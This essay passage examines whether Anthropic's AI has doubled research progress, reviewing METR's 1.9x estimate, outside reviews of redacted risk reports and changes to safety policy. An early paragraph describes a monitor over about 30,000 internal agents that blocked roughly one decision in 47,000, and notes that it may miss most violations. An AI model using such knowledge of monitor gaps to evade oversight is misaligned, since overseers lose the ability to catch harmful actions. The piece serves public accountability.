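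Even a perfect index would measure who does the work, not how much the work achieves. Claude could lead a quarter of the tasks and contribute little if those tasks were routine. It could also speed up research greatly without leading any tasks, by helping people with their own. Anthropic staff told METR that this kind of help was the main source of the acceleration.

The company published figures on supervision at the same time. About 30,000 AI agents were working at once on its most-used internal platform in August. An automatic monitor checked more than a billion of their decisions that month and blocked about one in 47,000. A low block rate could mean that the agents behaved well or that the monitor missed most of what they did wrong. Planting known violations and counting how many the monitor caught would help distinguish between these explanations.

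Safety work used about 6% of the computing power for AI research in one week of July. That share measures an input, and Anthropic noted that some safety research depends more on people than on computers.

### Has progress doubled?

Anthropic's policy on automated research avoids most of these problems because it measures the pace of progress. "Double the rate" means making as much progress in one year as the company would otherwise make in two. Suppose that in a normal year developers use three times as much computing power and make their methods three times as efficient, for a ninefold improvement. Two such years give an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9), so doubling the rate means achieving that in one year, rather than an 18-fold improvement. Doubling researchers' productivity would probably not be enough, since progress also depends on computing power.

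The new rate must be double the rate Anthropic would expect without much help from AI, and also double the fastest rate it has seen over at least three generations of models without such help. It must also be plausible that automation accounts for much of the doubling, in a way that makes further acceleration likely.

In July, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5 had not caused a dramatic acceleration, but its later estimates were closer to that threshold. The September system card for Opus 5.5 gave a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a blog article that quotes METR's study at length. The card for Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's estimate of 1.9 was higher because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released. Three of those models had finished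 training between July and October, so measuring only public models would have shown the acceleration late.

METR had access to Anthropic's data and staff for about 11 weeks. Its figure of 1.9 times the old rate comes from an index that combines many benchmarks, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, though with much uncertainty, which would mean that AI raised the old rate by 72% (0.8 × 0.9). The policy does not require AI to double the rate by itself, so the main question is whether a 1.9-fold increase counts as doubling.

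The policy does not state how certain Anthropic must be, and the choice of rule decides the answer.

| Possible rule | Result for an estimate of 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) |
|---|---|
| Crossed if a doubling cannot be ruled out | Crossed |
| Crossed if the best estimate is at least 2 | Not crossed |
| Crossed only if the whole interval is above 2 | Not crossed |

OpenAI took precautions with Astra once it could not rule out the Critical level. Anthropic's October 2024 policy placed the burden of proof similarly, requiring the company to make a positive case that a model was "sufficiently far" from a threshold. An estimate of 1.9 could not support that case. Under the company's current policy, the threshold is met "if we determine" that it is.

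The baseline is also open to dispute. METR compared recent progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, which it said might have been unusually slow. If Anthropic's fastest earlier period was 20% faster than this baseline, the ratio falls from 1.9 to about 1.6. The benchmarks may also exaggerate progress, because they consist of tasks that are easy to check. Overall, METR judged that the rate of progress had roughly doubled, but it would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

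Ajeya Cotra of METR read the study and the policy and thought Anthropic seemed to have already crossed the threshold. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to know exactly how much AI was speeding up research. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he promised the company would publish its own analysis within weeks, including its position relative to the policy.

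Once Anthropic concludes that a model has crossed this threshold, it must obtain an outside review of any risk report that has important parts removed. If it also has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it must delay development until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained. These requirements gave the company a reason to prefer a narrow reading of the threshold, particularly since it was planning to sell shares to the public that month. No evidence has emerged that this influenced its judgement.

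### Outside checks on the reports

METR reviewed a February 2026 risk report in which Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), the argument relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees because the model had reached the top of most tests of its ability to work alone.

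In the original review, METR (2026) judged this evidence inadequate. The sample was too small, the answers were too coarse, and people tend to answer such questions inaccurately. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because its own tests supported that conclusion and nobody had reported the model automating a whole field. The conclusion was probably right, but Anthropic's report gave readers no good reason to believe it.

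The review of Anthropic's August report was more critical of the result. METR compared the public and private versions with other internal data and concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Outsiders without access to the private data could not have discovered this.

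Anthropic then removed most of the evidence from METR's own report. METR had given it about 100 pages, and the cuts included the majority of what METR had found most informative. McCandlish defended the cuts, saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies speed up, which would increase the danger. That is a serious reason, but the cuts mean that the public has to trust METR instead of Anthropic. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for this work, though developers give it free use of their models.

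Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, wrote a detailed scoring guide and applied it to 16 companies using only public information. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%. The companies averaged 17% on protecting their models from theft, and 11 of them scored zero. A company with excellent security would also score zero if it published nothing about it. Because the score measures what outsiders can verify, it is a fair test of a public promise but a poor estimate of how well the companies protect their models.

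Reporting standards are meant to make such checks easier. METR (2025) describes STREAM, to which its staff contributed, as a standard for what companies should disclose to show that their tests were rigorous. It first covered chemical and biological weapons. Companies that sign the European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to define measurable levels of risk and report on their models to the EU's AI Office, so a regulator can see material that a company keeps from the public. STREAM and the code both improve the evidence, but a company could follow either faithfully and still report that its model was dangerous.

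The White House accord of September 2026 is weaker. Six technology companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, but the accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. Its terms concern how companies supervise themselves, and a company could meet them without reducing any risk.

### Why developers want flexible wording

Developers argue that the science is too immature for fixed tests. Anthropic says in its policy that it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. In 2024 it stopped using tests specified in advance because they might miss new dangers or raise a false alarm, and because its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one.

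Anthropic's experience supports part of this argument. Its original policy required stricter safeguards if a model could copy itself and survive independently. The company later decided that this ability, at the level it had chosen, did not justify them, and made it a reason for further tests instead. It had also promised a full assessment after every three months of improvements to a model. This poorly chosen interval became a target, and staff repeated evaluations when they could have been improving them, so Anthropic changed the interval to six months.

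Security is another reason to withhold details, because publishing exactly which attacks a filter stops would help people get around it. This justifies keeping some tests secret, but it does not explain why a threshold would lack a stated level of certainty. Anthropic could publish the rule "crossed if we cannot rule out a doubling" without helping any attacker.

The timing of some changes makes them harder to defend. Anthropic once promised to define the tests for its next safety level by the time it had developed models at the current one. It dropped that promise in March 2025, explaining that dangerous abilities do not fall neatly into levels. In May it released Claude Opus 4, its first model under safety level ASL-3, when the tests for ASL-4 would have been due. Eight days before that release, it also removed protection against sophisticated insiders from the ASL-3 security standard.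 Anthropic reasoned that the main danger came from large numbers of users, not from the few employees able to steal a model.

Both explanations are plausible. When a company changes a requirement just before it applies, outsiders cannot tell whether the company was correcting a mistake or avoiding a failure. Auditors of the EU recovery fund faced the same difficulty with targets that governments changed after requesting payment.

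Anthropic went further when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. It describes the original policy as a set of "if-then" commitments to introduce stricter safeguards if a model reached a certain capability. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of other companies from what it recommends for the whole industry, and much of the strictest material is now in the recommendations. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while careless ones continued, the careless ones would set the pace. It also replaced some commitments with a published "roadmap" of goals, which it calls "not hard commitments", and it grades its own progress toward them.

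This argument about competition gives a reason for not promising to pause, but it does not address measurement. An industry-wide rule would need clear thresholds even more than a single company's policy does, because rival companies would have to agree on when someone had crossed one.

In July 2026 Anthropic revised the research threshold again. If a chip shortage would have halved the rate of progress but AI kept it steady, AI would have doubled the rate compared with what it would have been without AI. Anthropic decided that this would not count, because steady progress is not a runaway process. That reasoning is sound if the danger is runaway progress. But if the shortage then ended, progress could jump to double the old rate with no change in the models, and the company would have had no formal warning.

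The most precise requirements in Anthropic's policy concern documents. The policy sets the number of months between risk reports and requires at least 200 employees to see the complete version. About once a year, an outside firm must check whether the company followed its procedures, but not whether those procedures worked. Some recent changes strengthened supervision. Since April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to demand an outside review, and since July, the company has had to disclose every cut it makes to a public report.

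Anthropic could set a research threshold that outsiders can check, even without a perfect measure of progress. It could name the index and the baseline period, include internal models, and state in advance how much uncertainty it will tolerate. If it later found a better index, it could publish both results for a year before dropping the old one.
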